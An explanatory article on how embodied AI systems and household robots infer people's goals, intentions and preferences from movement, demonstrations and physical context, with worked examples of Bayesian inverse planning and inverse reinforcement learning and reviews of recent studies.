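# How embodied AI agents infer human intentions from physical context

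## What a robot must infer, and from what evidence

An embodied agent is an AI system, such as a household robot, that perceives and acts through a body in a physical or simulated space. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a repeating cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, in which the robot estimates its surroundings from sensor readings, uses that estimate to decide what to do, and then moves accordingly. When a robot works near people, it must also estimate what they want, which no sensor measures. It has to infer this from their behaviour and from the physical context, meaning the layout, objects, obstacles, bodies and traces of past activity around them.

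Suppose a woman walks towards a closed kitchen door with a heavy shopping bag in each hand, and a robot stands nearby. Almost anyone watching would say she wants the door open. That is roughly right, but it combines several separate things, and a robot that confuses them will help in the wrong way.

Her *goal* is the state of the world she is trying to bring about, which is having the shopping in the kitchen. Opening the door is only a step towards it. Her *intention* is that goal together with her plan for reaching it. She may plan to press the handle down with an elbow, or to set one bag on the floor. A robot that reaches for the handle just as her elbow comes down has inferred her goal but not her intention. A *preference* is a lasting tendency to rank some outcomes or ways of acting above others, such as a dislike of putting food on the floor. Her *values* are what she believes, on reflection,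 to be worth wanting, and she may not always act on them. Someone recovering from a stroke might let the robot open every door because it is quicker, but still believe that she ought to be exercising her weak arm. A *norm* is a shared expectation about acceptable behaviour that applies whatever she wants. If the door led to an occupied bathroom, the robot should knock first, even if her bags were heavy.

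One walk down a corridor gives much better evidence about some of these than others. Three steps towards the door are good evidence about the goal but weak evidence about the plan. A robot needs to observe someone repeatedly to infer a preference. The stroke patient's value might never show in her behaviour, and watching her would never reveal the rule about bathrooms.

### Four kinds of evidence

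The first kind of evidence is movement, which covers where a person walks, looks and reaches. A robot can use inverse planning, which means working out which goal would make the movement a sensible plan.

The second kind of evidence is demonstrations and corrections. The person shows the robot how to do a task, or pushes its arm aside when it does the task badly, and inverse reinforcement learning turns these examples into a formula for what the person wants.

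Speech and gesture are the third kind of evidence, and they are harder to interpret than they seem. When someone carrying bags at a door says "could you get that?", the robot must use the bags, the door and perhaps a nod as clues to what "that" means.

The last kind of evidence is the state of the surroundings, which can be informative even when nobody is in the room. A wedge lying beside the kitchen door suggests that somebody likes the door open.

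Builders of assistive robots already use most of these. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) lists the cues used in recent systems: changes in the visible scene, how people handle objects, gaze, indirect instructions, speech and dialogue. Its own robot adds a memory, built up over days, of how a particular user has acted and what help they received. *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (2026) instead classifies systems by what triggers the robot to act. At the kitchen door, "open the door, please" would be an explicit request and "my hands are full" an implicit one. If a bag splits and the robot comes over unasked, the trigger is an event, and the robot has no request to interpret.

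### The same act in two contexts

Physical context provides clues about intentions and also changes what an action is evidence of. The standard illustration comes from developmental psychology. In 1988, Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult who leaned forward and switched on a lamp with their forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the infants did the same, although using a hand would have been much easier.

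György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the study in 2002 with one change. The adult's hands were free when she demonstrated to 13 infants. For another 14, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands, then used her forehead as before. According to *Beyond rational imitation*, a later paper by Király, Csibra and Gergely, 69% of the infants in the hands-free group used their own heads, compared with 21% in the hands-occupied group. All the infants also used their hands.

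The 2002 explanation was that infants consider whether the demonstrator's hands were free. On this account, if she could have used a hand but used her head instead, infants infer that using the head matters. If her hands were occupied, they infer that she used her head only because she had to, so an infant with two free hands has no reason to copy her. Psychologists call this "rational imitation", and it is the kind of inference we would like a robot to make.

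Whether infants make it is another matter. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, first reproduced the effect: 10 of 14 infants imitated when the hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But an adult bundled up in a blanket is also an odd sight, and it might simply draw attention away from the head. So for a third group the adult wore the blanket all through a five-minute warm-up. Her hands were just as occupied, and if anything the infants had more time to notice. Now 11 of 15 imitated. This is the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. (A fourth condition, with free hands and distracting red smileys on the table, gave 8 of 15, too close to both original groups to settle anything.)

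Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2011. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they bend forward, so the hands-free adult's movement matches one they can already make, while the wrapped-up adult's does not. In *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally*, Paulus (2012) also objected on conceptual grounds that the rational account presupposes, among other things, that infants can perceive what other people are able to do. A commentary, *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that the 2011 results fit the rational account as well.

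Király and colleagues, a group that included two of the original experimenters, conceded that the 2002 explanation was close to unfalsifiable, since it counted both copying and not copying as signs of rationality. They then ran both blanket conditions in two ways. In one, the adult called the infant by name and made eye contact. In the other, she ignored the infant, who watched from a play area about two metres away. Whether her hands were free affected imitation only when she addressed the infant, even though looking times did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers now propose that infants treat an action addressed to them as a lesson and keep the parts that the situation does not explain. The infants kept a fairly abstract version of the action. Of the 28 who imitated, only three began with the forehead; the rest used a mouth, nose or cheek, or leaned in close.

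In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) tested 63 children and found no effect, with 46.2% imitating when the adult's hands were visible and 45.9% when a blanket covered them. The adult neither shivered nor said she was cold, which may explain the result, though they point out that another group had found the effect without spoken cues.

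So the effect is real in some set-ups, but its explanation is still open. *Popperian Dogs*, a 2026 review of reasoning in dogs, nonetheless presents the 2002 interpretation as settled. The experiment is safer as an illustration of the inference than as proof that infants make it. Two details of the dispute also apply to robots. An action that someone performs for an observer is different evidence from the same action that the observer merely happens to see, which is one reason to keep demonstrations separate from ordinary movement. And a learner can produce the right pattern of behaviour without inferring an intention, simply because a blanket drew its attention.

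### Putting the inference into numbers

Putting the lamp inference in a form a robot can compute requires four terms. A *state* is a description of how things are at one moment, such as the lamp being off and the person's hands holding a blanket. An *action* is something the person can do that changes the state. Each action has a *cost*, a single number that combines effort, time, discomfort and failure to get what the person wanted. A *reward function* is a formula that scores states or actions by how much the person is assumed to want them, so a cost is a negative reward.

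Bayes' rule then gives the way to revise a belief about someone's goal after seeing an action:

P(goal | action, context) = P(action | goal, context) × P(goal | context) / P(action | context)

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal after the robot has seen the evidence. The first term on the right is the *likelihood*, the probability of the action if the person has that goal. The second is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the robot sees the action. The divisor is the total probability of the action across all candidate goals, and it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

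The hard part is the likelihood. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(action | goal, context) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so an action's probability is the right-hand side for that action divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all available actions. The function exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, and the minus sign makes high-cost actions less likely. The rationality parameter β, which is zero or more, sets how reliably the person picks the lowest-cost action. Each extra unit of cost divides an action's odds by e to the power β, so people in this model make mistakes, but seldom high-cost ones.

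In the lamp example, we assign a penalty of 1 to touching the lamp with a free hand and 3 to touching it with the head. If the hands are holding a blanket, using one lets the cold in, which raises the penalty for a hand touch to 4. The two candidate goals are to light the lamp and to light it *with the head*. Under the second goal, a hand touch fails, which adds a penalty of 10. Each goal starts with a probability of 50%, and β is 1.

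With free hands and the plain goal, the hand touch gets a weight of exp(−1) = 0.37 and the head touch exp(−3) = 0.05, so the probability of a head touch is 0.05 / (0.37 + 0.05), or about 0.12. Under the head goal, a head touch is almost certain. Bayes' rule therefore gives the head goal a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12), or about 89%. When the adult makes the same movement with occupied hands, the probability of the head goal is only 58%, because a head touch is already quite likely under the plain goal, at 0.73.

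Other values of β show what the parameter does:

| β | Probability that the head matters, hands free | Probability that the head matters, hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 58% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 51% |

Context enters this calculation only through the costs, and β sets how much the costs count. At β = 0, people act at random, so the robot learns nothing from watching them and the blanket is irrelevant. If the robot sets β too high, it will draw very confident conclusions from an action that may have been a mistake.

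The costs above are invented, and a real robot needs a source for them. β is no easier to determine, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every cost. The robot therefore cannot separate the two from a person's choices alone.

### Home robots in late 2026

Robots in homes do little to infer people's intentions so far. Most carry out chores that somebody has specified, and even those are difficult. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged laundry folding and tidying to be closest to everyday use. The other household tasks they assessed, including cooking and kitchen cleaning, were further off. The main bottleneck was getting robots to work in new homes and with unfamiliar objects.

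In September, the company Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes where they had never trained, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The trials covered tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and partly finished tasks counted as failures. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%.

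Robots are now better at following instructions than at inferring what people want. They can take spoken instructions and act on them in cluttered spaces, as Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports, though doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day. Current products rely on instructions, and people help with what the robots can't do alone. Owners of NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from 1X, assign it chores by voice or in an app. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, it manages only basic chores alone, and an employee in a virtual-reality headset can steer it remotely for the rest. Tau Robotics rents out cleaning robots in San Francisco for $30 an hour, and remote technicians supervise them. Its chief executive told CBS News, in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, that the robot "doesn't know where to vacuum"; humans mostly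 direct that. In ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), a wheeled robot that helps a man with dementia in New Hampshire asks him whether he wants to exercise now, yes or no, instead of guessing.

Training data explain part of this reliance on instructions. Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Action Reasoning for Proactive Robots from Human-Centered Multimodal Observations*, note that most robot-learning datasets pair what the robot observes with a stated task or with low-level motor actions, so the robot never has to work out what to do. When they gave general-purpose AI models recordings of people and no instruction, the models struggled to choose a suitable action, such as, perhaps, bringing water to someone who coughs over a meal. Training on about 10,000 such recordings, each 5 to 15 seconds long, improved the choices substantially. But thirty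 participants, all with backgrounds in electronics or electrical engineering, acted out the scenes, which probably makes the cues clearer than those in a real kitchen. The models are also trained to predict the action the robot should take, while the person's need is recorded only for later analysis. A model can therefore learn to fetch water after a cough without explicitly estimating what the person wants.

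## Inferring a goal from a person's movements

Inverse planning means inferring a person's goal from their actions, the reverse of planning actions to reach a goal. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) formulated this as a probability calculation and tested it against people's judgments. They compared inverse planning to vision, which researchers often describe as computer graphics run backwards.

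The procedure has four steps:

1. List the goals the person might have and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out what every available next action would cost in total, counting the action itself and the cheapest way to finish from there.
3. When the person acts, use the noisily rational model to compute how probable that action was under each goal.
4. Multiply each goal's probability by that number, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

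Step 2, planning, takes most of the computing time. In Baker and colleagues' version, every move adds a penalty of 1 (√2 for a diagonal move) until the person reaches the goal, and standing still also adds 1. The plan with the smallest total penalty is therefore the shortest route.

### Tea or the fridge

A woman stands in a kitchen, some distance from a tea cupboard on her left and a fridge on her right. The robot starts by giving each a probability of 0.5 of being her goal.

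If she wants tea, a step to the left shortens the rest of her route by one step, while a step to the right lengthens it by one. Stepping right therefore makes her total route two steps longer than stepping left. With β at 1, the odds of her stepping left are exp(2) to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. If she wants the fridge, the probabilities are reversed, and she steps left with a probability of 0.12.

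When she steps left, the probability of tea becomes 0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88. A second step left multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1, and raises the probability to 0.98. With β at 0.5, the probability is 0.73 after the first step and 0.88 after the second. Halving β therefore doubles the number of steps the robot needs to reach a given confidence, which matters if β is partly a guess.

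When the prior favors one goal, the robot needs more evidence to infer another. If the woman usually goes to the fridge at this hour and the robot gives that goal a prior probability of 0.8, one step to the left (with β at 1) raises the probability of tea to only 0.65.

If a wall stands a couple of paces to her right, she can reach the fridge only by going left first and looping round behind it. A step to the right leads to a dead end and adds 2 steps to her route, whichever thing she wants. A step to the left therefore has a probability of 0.88 under both goals, and the calculation becomes 0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.88), or 0.5. She takes the same two steps as before, but the robot learns nothing from them. This is true for any value of β, so the robot has to wait until the two routes separate.

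### How well the method matches human judgment

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, and that it could pass through gaps in the walls but not the walls themselves. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

Walls affected people's ratings much as they affect the kitchen calculation. When the alien walked round a solid wall, people gave similar ratings to the two goals in the corners beyond it. When the wall had a gap offering a short cut to the lower corner, and the alien walked round it anyway, people rated that corner significantly less likely. An alien heading there would have taken the short cut. A robot therefore needs a map of the room as well as a record of the person's path, because the routes a person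 could have taken but didn't are also evidence of their goal.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien take up to four routes to the same goal and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The researchers compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning, each with a different assumption about goals, and with a simple rule that uses only the last movement. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

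| Assumption | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | .82 | .57 | −.03 |
| The goal can change on the way | .97 | .95 | .54 |
| There may be a stop on the way | .93 | .58 | .96 |
| The goal is whatever the last movement points to | .96 | .91 | .54 |

The last row slightly weakens the case for inverse planning, because in the first experiment a rule with no memory did almost as well as the best planning model. The rule worked because an alien heading straight for something usually wants it. It failed on a minority of clips, in which the latest steps pointed equally at two goals but the alien had earlier gone round a wall instead of through its gap. People remembered the detour and rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule gave them equal ratings. The rule would probably be enough for a robot in an open room, but a robot among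 counters, doors and other people would need inverse planning.

No single assumption about goals works in every situation. In the third experiment, some aliens kept making a detour through the same spot, and people inferred that the aliens meant to stop there. Only the version of the model that allowed for stops could reproduce this inference.

A robot that allows for a change of goal responds much faster when the woman in the kitchen turns back. Suppose she takes two steps towards the tea and then one back. With a fixed goal and β at 1, the robot still gives tea a probability of 0.88, and it needs a second step back to return to 0.5. If the robot instead assumes a 25% chance after every step that she chooses again between the two goals, the first step back lowers the probability of tea to 0.43 and the second lowers it to 0.10. However, the robot also forgets good evidence sooner.

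These correlations measure how closely the models match people's ratings, not how accurately they infer the alien's goal. The groups were small and drawn from MIT's volunteer pool, and the researchers tuned β and the other settings to fit the ratings, though they cross-validated the results. The models also assume that the alien knows the whole maze, so they don't cover people with false beliefs about where things are.

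### Planning with a body

A dot has no hands to fill and no weight to balance. For a person with shopping bags, or someone in a wheelchair, the cheapest plan depends on the body. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, introduced GenEA, short for Generative Embodied Agent, which extends inverse planning to bodies and the objects they move. It plans at three levels:

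- The top level chooses symbolic actions, such as picking up a block, setting it aside or fixing it in its final place. For crossing a row of platforms, the actions are stepping, jumping and turning.
- The middle level works out how the limbs would move to carry out each action. It adds a small random error to where a block or a foot ends up, since nobody is perfectly precise.
- The bottom level runs a physics simulation, like the ones in video games, to find out what the objects then do under gravity.

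The next action starts from the simulated result, and the search continues until every sequence has been tried. Each plan that reaches the goal then gets a probability proportional to exp(−κ × energy), where energy is the total kinetic energy of the movements and κ plays the same role as β. All goals start out equally likely.

GenEA compares two possible goals by finding each goal's most probable plan that includes the observed action. If those plans had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, it would give the first goal a weight of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

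The physics level matters when objects move by themselves. In one trial, a black block leaned at a slight angle and a person had to move a yellow block. Removing the yellow block let the black one drop upright into its final place, so one hand was enough. In another trial, which differed only in the angle, the black block leaned further and would not drop into place by itself. People and GenEA both slightly favoured a one-handed first move in the first trial and strongly favoured a two-handed one in the second.

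Shah and colleagues ran three experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, people either saw a hand pick up one or two blocks and judged which of two arrangements the agent was aiming for, or saw the starting and final arrangements and judged which first action led from one to the other. GenEA's outputs correlated with their judgments at .88. In the second, people judged whether somebody had rearranged the blocks with one hand or two (correlation .93). In the third, they rated how hard it would be for a figure to cross a row of platforms (correlation .91).

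Only the first of these experiments is about goals, and its figure combines goal questions with action questions. The figure also leaves out 23 of the 83 recruits, whom the researchers excluded under a rule fixed in advance because their answers to repeated trials disagreed. The other two experiments test whether GenEA's plans resemble the ones people imagine, which is useful support because inverse planning depends on getting the plans right.

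GenEA matched people's judgments significantly better than the same planner without the physics level. The difference was clearest with the platforms. People and GenEA both rated light wooden platforms as harder to cross than heavy stone ones of the same shape, while the planner without physics did not distinguish between them. GenEA also outperformed simple rules, such as counting the blocks still to move, and a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a scene.

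The VLM comparison is the weakest. The VLM was GPT-5, from 2025, and newer ones might do better. It also worked from pictures, whereas GenEA received the exact position and shape of every object. A robot would first have to extract these details from its cameras, a step Shah and colleagues leave to future work.

### Too many goals and plans to list

GenEA's exhaustive search is feasible because there are at most five blocks and two candidate goals. But a real kitchen with 50 objects and 20 places to put them has 1,000 goals of the form "this cup on that shelf" and nearly half a million pairs of such goals. Exact inverse planning has to plan for every one of them, so its computing time grows with the product of the number of goals, the time needed to plan for each, and the number of steps the robot observes.

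A robot can reduce both the planning it does and the number of goals it considers. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to reduce the planning, called sequential inverse plan search. The method assumes that people plan a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. So the robot doesn't need to work out how someone would boil the kettle until they have at least reached the kitchen.

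The method keeps a collection of guesses, each made up of a goal and the first part of a plan for it. When the person moves, the method does the following:

1. It extends any guess whose plan has run out or did not foresee the present situation.
2. It raises the weight of guesses that predicted what happened and lowers the weight of the rest.
3. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the poor ones and copies the good ones.
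4. It can also bring back goals it dropped earlier, if the person now seems to be close to them.

Statisticians call this kind of algorithm a particle filter, and the guesses are its particles.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared sequential inverse plan search with a conventional method that works out the best action in every situation for every goal. One test was a maze of locked doors, keys and three gems, with about 100,000 possible states. The conventional method took nearly an hour (3,326 seconds) to start, and even then it hadn't finished its planning properly. Three-quarters of the way through each path, its top guess was right 33% of the time, which is chance. Sequential inverse plan search started in 3.3 seconds and was right 74% of the time. The conventional method reached 80% when the researchers gave it advance knowledge of the paths, which no real robot could have. In a taxi world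 with 125 states, the conventional method was faster and, late in each path, more accurate (92% against 67%), which suggests that sampling helps when planning takes a lot of computation.

The assumption about planning also changes which goal a model infers. In one maze, the agent picks up a key, seems to be heading for the yellow gem, and then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue one. A model that treats every mistake as a random slip can account for the turn as one slip undoing another, so it still rates yellow as more likely. Sequential inverse plan search switches to blue, as people do. Over ten such paths, its inferences correlated with those of eight people at .89, compared with .51 for the conventional method. The gap is large, but a study with eight people is only a pilot.

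This version still needed a complete list of goals, and in the reported tests it kept ten guesses for each goal. That is manageable when the list is short. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), which added speech to inverse planning, had at most a dozen goals and listed them all.

When the list of possible goals is long, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses the person's progress to narrow it. Someone who has filled a kettle probably wants tea, or perhaps noodles, so the method doesn't need to consider everything else people do in a kitchen. At each step, it proposes a few goals that the person's actions so far could lead to. It then uses inverse planning to check each goal against all the earlier actions, and keeps the ones that fit best.

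One test of inverse planning uses a game in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word that observers have to guess. If the stack reads "ink" and there is a loose P, "pink" is a natural guess. Suppose the agent then puts a T on top of the P. "Pink" would still complete the stack, but someone spelling it would be unlikely to cover the letter they needed next, so inverse planning rules it out.

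Each of the 16 scenarios had between 145 and 807 possible English words, and 100 people made guesses. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, the method's overlap with people's guesses was 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept. This was only slightly higher than the 0.31 for exact inference over the whole dictionary and the 0.30 to 0.32 for completing the stack without checking the earlier actions. Two random halves of the participants overlapped by only 0.44, so there wasn't much agreement for the method to match.

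The version that kept only two guesses at a time behaved most like people, including in how misleading first moves led it astray. It gave the true word an average probability of 15%, compared with 18% for the version that kept ten. A psychologist would therefore prefer the two-guess version, while the ten-guess version is the better choice for a robot, although both probabilities are low.

### When the true goal is not on the list

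Back in the kitchen, without the wall, suppose the woman is going to the back door, which is beyond the tea cupboard. The robot's list of possible goals includes only tea and the fridge. After three steps to the left, she reaches the cupboard, and the probability of tea is above 99%. Each step past the cupboard takes her away from both listed goals and has a probability of 0.12 under either, so the probability of tea is still above 99% when she leaves the house.

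Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1, so they show which of those goals best fits the person's movements. Even when the arithmetic is correct, that goal can still be a very poor fit.

Inferring the wrong goal is a serious problem in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot arm and the software adjusts the steering towards the goal it has inferred. The user then has to steer against the software's adjustments. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem on a simulated arm, using an ideal path to a goal that wasn't on the software's list. The probability assigned to one of the listed goals quickly went to 1. If the software's share of control had increased with that probability, the user would have had no control left.

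Their remedy is to stop treating β as a fixed number. For each listed goal, the robot estimates the β that would best explain the movements so far:

estimated β = (t × k) / (2 × excess cost)

Here t is the number of time steps and k is the number of independent ways the person can move the arm. The excess cost is the cost of the movement so far, plus the lowest possible cost of finishing, minus the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from the start. If someone is pursuing a goal, the excess cost for that goal stays small and the estimate is high. If the estimate is low for every goal, the person is either behaving very erratically or doing something that isn't on the list.

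The formula is an approximation for smooth arm movements, but it can also illustrate the kitchen example, where k is 1. Suppose the cupboard is three steps to the woman's left and the fridge is three steps to her right. After walking six steps left, she would need 3 more to get back to the cupboard, for a total of 9 instead of the direct 3. The excess is 6, so the estimated β is 6 / 12, or 0.5. For the fridge, the excess is 12 and the estimate is 0.25. Zurek and colleagues set the user's share of control at 1 divided by the highest-ranked goal's β, up to a maximum of 1, so either value would leave the person in full control.

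When every estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks for a few demonstrations of the new task, learns a cost function from them and adds it to the list. In a user study, this method significantly outperformed earlier ones on unlisted tasks and still performed well on listed tasks.

The check has limits. In the kitchen, tea explains the woman's path perfectly for the first three steps, so the robot can't discover its mistake until she walks past the cupboard. By then it may have opened the door for her. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), an earlier paper on the same kind of check, describes a related weakness in which a wrong list fits the behaviour well enough that the mismatch looks like slight noise. The longer and more flexible the list, the more likely something on it will fit.

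The same paper acknowledges that the check cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of the person. Someone with a tremor may steer badly towards a goal that is on the list. The estimated β would then be low for every goal, and the robot would withdraw help from a user who particularly needs it.

Another response is to keep updating the list of possible goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a robot arm that does this with a large language model. From time to time, the model receives a written description of the scene and of the goals already completed or rejected, and it proposes new goals. For instance, after the user steers the arm to open the oven, the model might add "put food in the oven" to the list. Between these updates, the robot reweights the goals several times by comparing the user's joystick movements with those each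 goal would require.

In a study with 12 people, this reduced the time users spent steering and improved their satisfaction compared with existing methods. That is only indirect evidence that the robot had the right goals on its list, and users still had to correct small errors in how the arm carried them out. A language model also tends to propose what people usually do, so it may miss valid but unlikely goals. Fu and colleagues give the example of putting a sponge in the microwave, which some people do to disinfect it. Their system therefore returns full control to the user if the user's movements match none of the proposed goals.

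## Learning what matters to a person from demonstrations and corrections

After a robot correctly infers that someone wants a cup of coffee on the table, it still has to work out how they want it carried there. The person may care about speed, or about keeping hot coffee away from a laptop, and watching them take a few steps towards the table reveals little about how they weigh the two. A robot can learn these trade-offs from demonstrations and corrections.

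### Copying actions or inferring the reward

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. In behaviour cloning, the robot records what the demonstrator did in each situation and trains a model to output the same action in similar situations. This requires neither a reward function nor a planner. Gammelli and colleagues explain that the main weakness is covariate shift. A small error puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, so its next action is a little worse, and the errors accumulate. The DAgger algorithm reduces this problem by letting the robot act, asking the expert for the right action in every situation the robot reached, and retraining on the enlarged dataset.

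Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, which the robot then uses to plan. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of learning to drive across a city. A system trained to copy the expert's actions learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at one the expert never visited. IRL could find that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful on any street.

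The same difference appears when someone rearranges a room. Suppose every demonstration shows the cup going around a laptop on the left of a desk, and the laptop then moves to the right. A clone trained only on positions will still swing around the empty left side, possibly straight over the laptop. A clone that can see the laptop may cope if the demonstrations covered enough laptop positions. A robot that has learned a penalty for passing over laptops can plan a new path immediately, but it needs a map of the room, a planner and a suitable list of features that might matter. If laptops aren't on the list, it will plan a path over one as readily as any other.

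According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published real-world use of IRL is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Road travel suits the method unusually well because the map is good and drivers supply demonstrations without being asked. Economists use closely related mathematics to predict behaviour under new conditions. For example, Denmark's tax on new cars had varied too little for researchers to predict the effect of a cut directly from past data, so they estimated what car buyers want and used that to calculate how buyers would respond to a cut.

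### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

Maximum-entropy IRL applies the noisily rational model to whole routes instead of single actions:

P(route) ∝ exp(β × reward of the route)

The reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of a route, such as its length or whether it passes over a laptop. Each weight is the amount that one unit of its feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Many sets of probabilities would reproduce the demonstrator's average features. This formula gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, which requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data.

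The robot finds the weights as follows:

1. Choose the features.
2. Guess a weight for each.
3. Plan with those weights, to find how probable each route would be.
4. Average each feature over the planned routes and compare it with the average in the demonstrations.
5. Raise the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the plan, lower the weight of any that is less common, and return to step 3 until the averages match.

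Suppose a demonstrator can move a cup 4 metres over a laptop or 6 metres around it, and goes around 9 times in 10. The features are the path's length and whether it passes over the laptop. We set the penalty for length at 1 per metre and β at 1, so the only unknown is the penalty for passing over the laptop.

The robot first guesses a penalty of 0 for crossing over the laptop. The route over the laptop then costs 4 and the route around it costs 6, so the model predicts the short route with a probability of exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)), or 0.88. The demonstrator took that route on only 0.10 of trips. The model therefore predicts 0.78 too many crossings per trip, and the robot raises the penalty by this excess times a step size of 5, to 3.9. That lowers the predicted frequency to 0.13, which is still slightly too high, so the penalty rises to 4.05, then 4.12, and settles at about 4.2.

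With only two routes, we can check the answer directly. The odds of going around are 9 to 1, so

9 = exp(β × (4 + penalty − 6)), which gives penalty = 2 + (ln 9) / β

The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the penalty is 4.2 when β is 1. Of that, 2 offsets the extra distance, and the rest accounts for how seldom the demonstrator takes the short route. When β is 0.5, the penalty rises to about 6.4, because people who choose less reliably must dislike the short route more to avoid it 9 times in 10.

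If all ten demonstrations go around, the formula gives infinite odds and an infinite best-fitting penalty. A builder therefore has to add a prior that favours moderate weights. Otherwise, ten trips would be enough to make the robot accept a detour of any length.

In a real room, step 3 takes the most computation because the robot has to solve a new planning problem every time it adjusts the weights.

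### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

A reward function that gives zero to everything fits any demonstration if we require only that the demonstrated behaviour be the best available, because all behaviours then score the same. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study the whole set of reward functions that fit, allowing demonstrators to err by a stated amount. They prove that adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A flat reward stays in the set however many demonstrators they add.

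The noisily rational model does rule out a flat reward in the laptop example, because a flat reward would predict going around the laptop half the time. But the model leaves other ambiguities. We assumed that each metre reduces the reward by 1. If each metre reduces it by 2, a penalty of 6.2 fits the demonstrations exactly as well.

The demonstrator's motive is harder to infer if the long route is also the only well-lit one, because they may be protecting the laptop or avoiding the dark. The short route now has two possible penalties, one for the laptop and one for darkness, and the data determine only their sum, 4.2. Either penalty could account for the whole sum, or they could share it in any proportion. More demonstrations in this room would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not show how to divide it.

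While the room stays the same, the robot can perform almost as well as the demonstrator without knowing why the demonstrator's routes are good. Gammelli and colleagues give a short proof that if the robot's average features differ from the demonstrator's by at most some small amount, its total reward also differs by at most that amount, whatever the true weights are, provided they don't exceed an agreed limit.

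Suppose somebody moves the lamp, so that the short route, still over the laptop, is now lit and the long route is dark. If the robot started with both penalties at 0, steps 3 to 5 will have raised them together, to 2.1 each. It now scores the short route at 6.1 and the long one at 8.1, where lower is better, so it carries the coffee over the laptop. If the demonstrator cared only about the laptop, this is wrong, and the robot's earlier performance would have given no sign of the problem.

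### Demonstrations in varied environments

One demonstration in the rearranged room would have largely settled whether the person cares about the laptop or the light. Someone who cares only about the laptop takes the dark detour with probability 0.90, while someone who cares only about the light does so with probability 0.002. Varying the length of the detour helps to estimate the demonstrator's penalty for each extra metre. If the detour added 4 metres instead of 2, the demonstrator would take it 55% of the time with a penalty of 1 per metre, but only 14% of the time with a penalty of 2.

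Theorists had already shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues addressed which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. They prove that the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of available environments.

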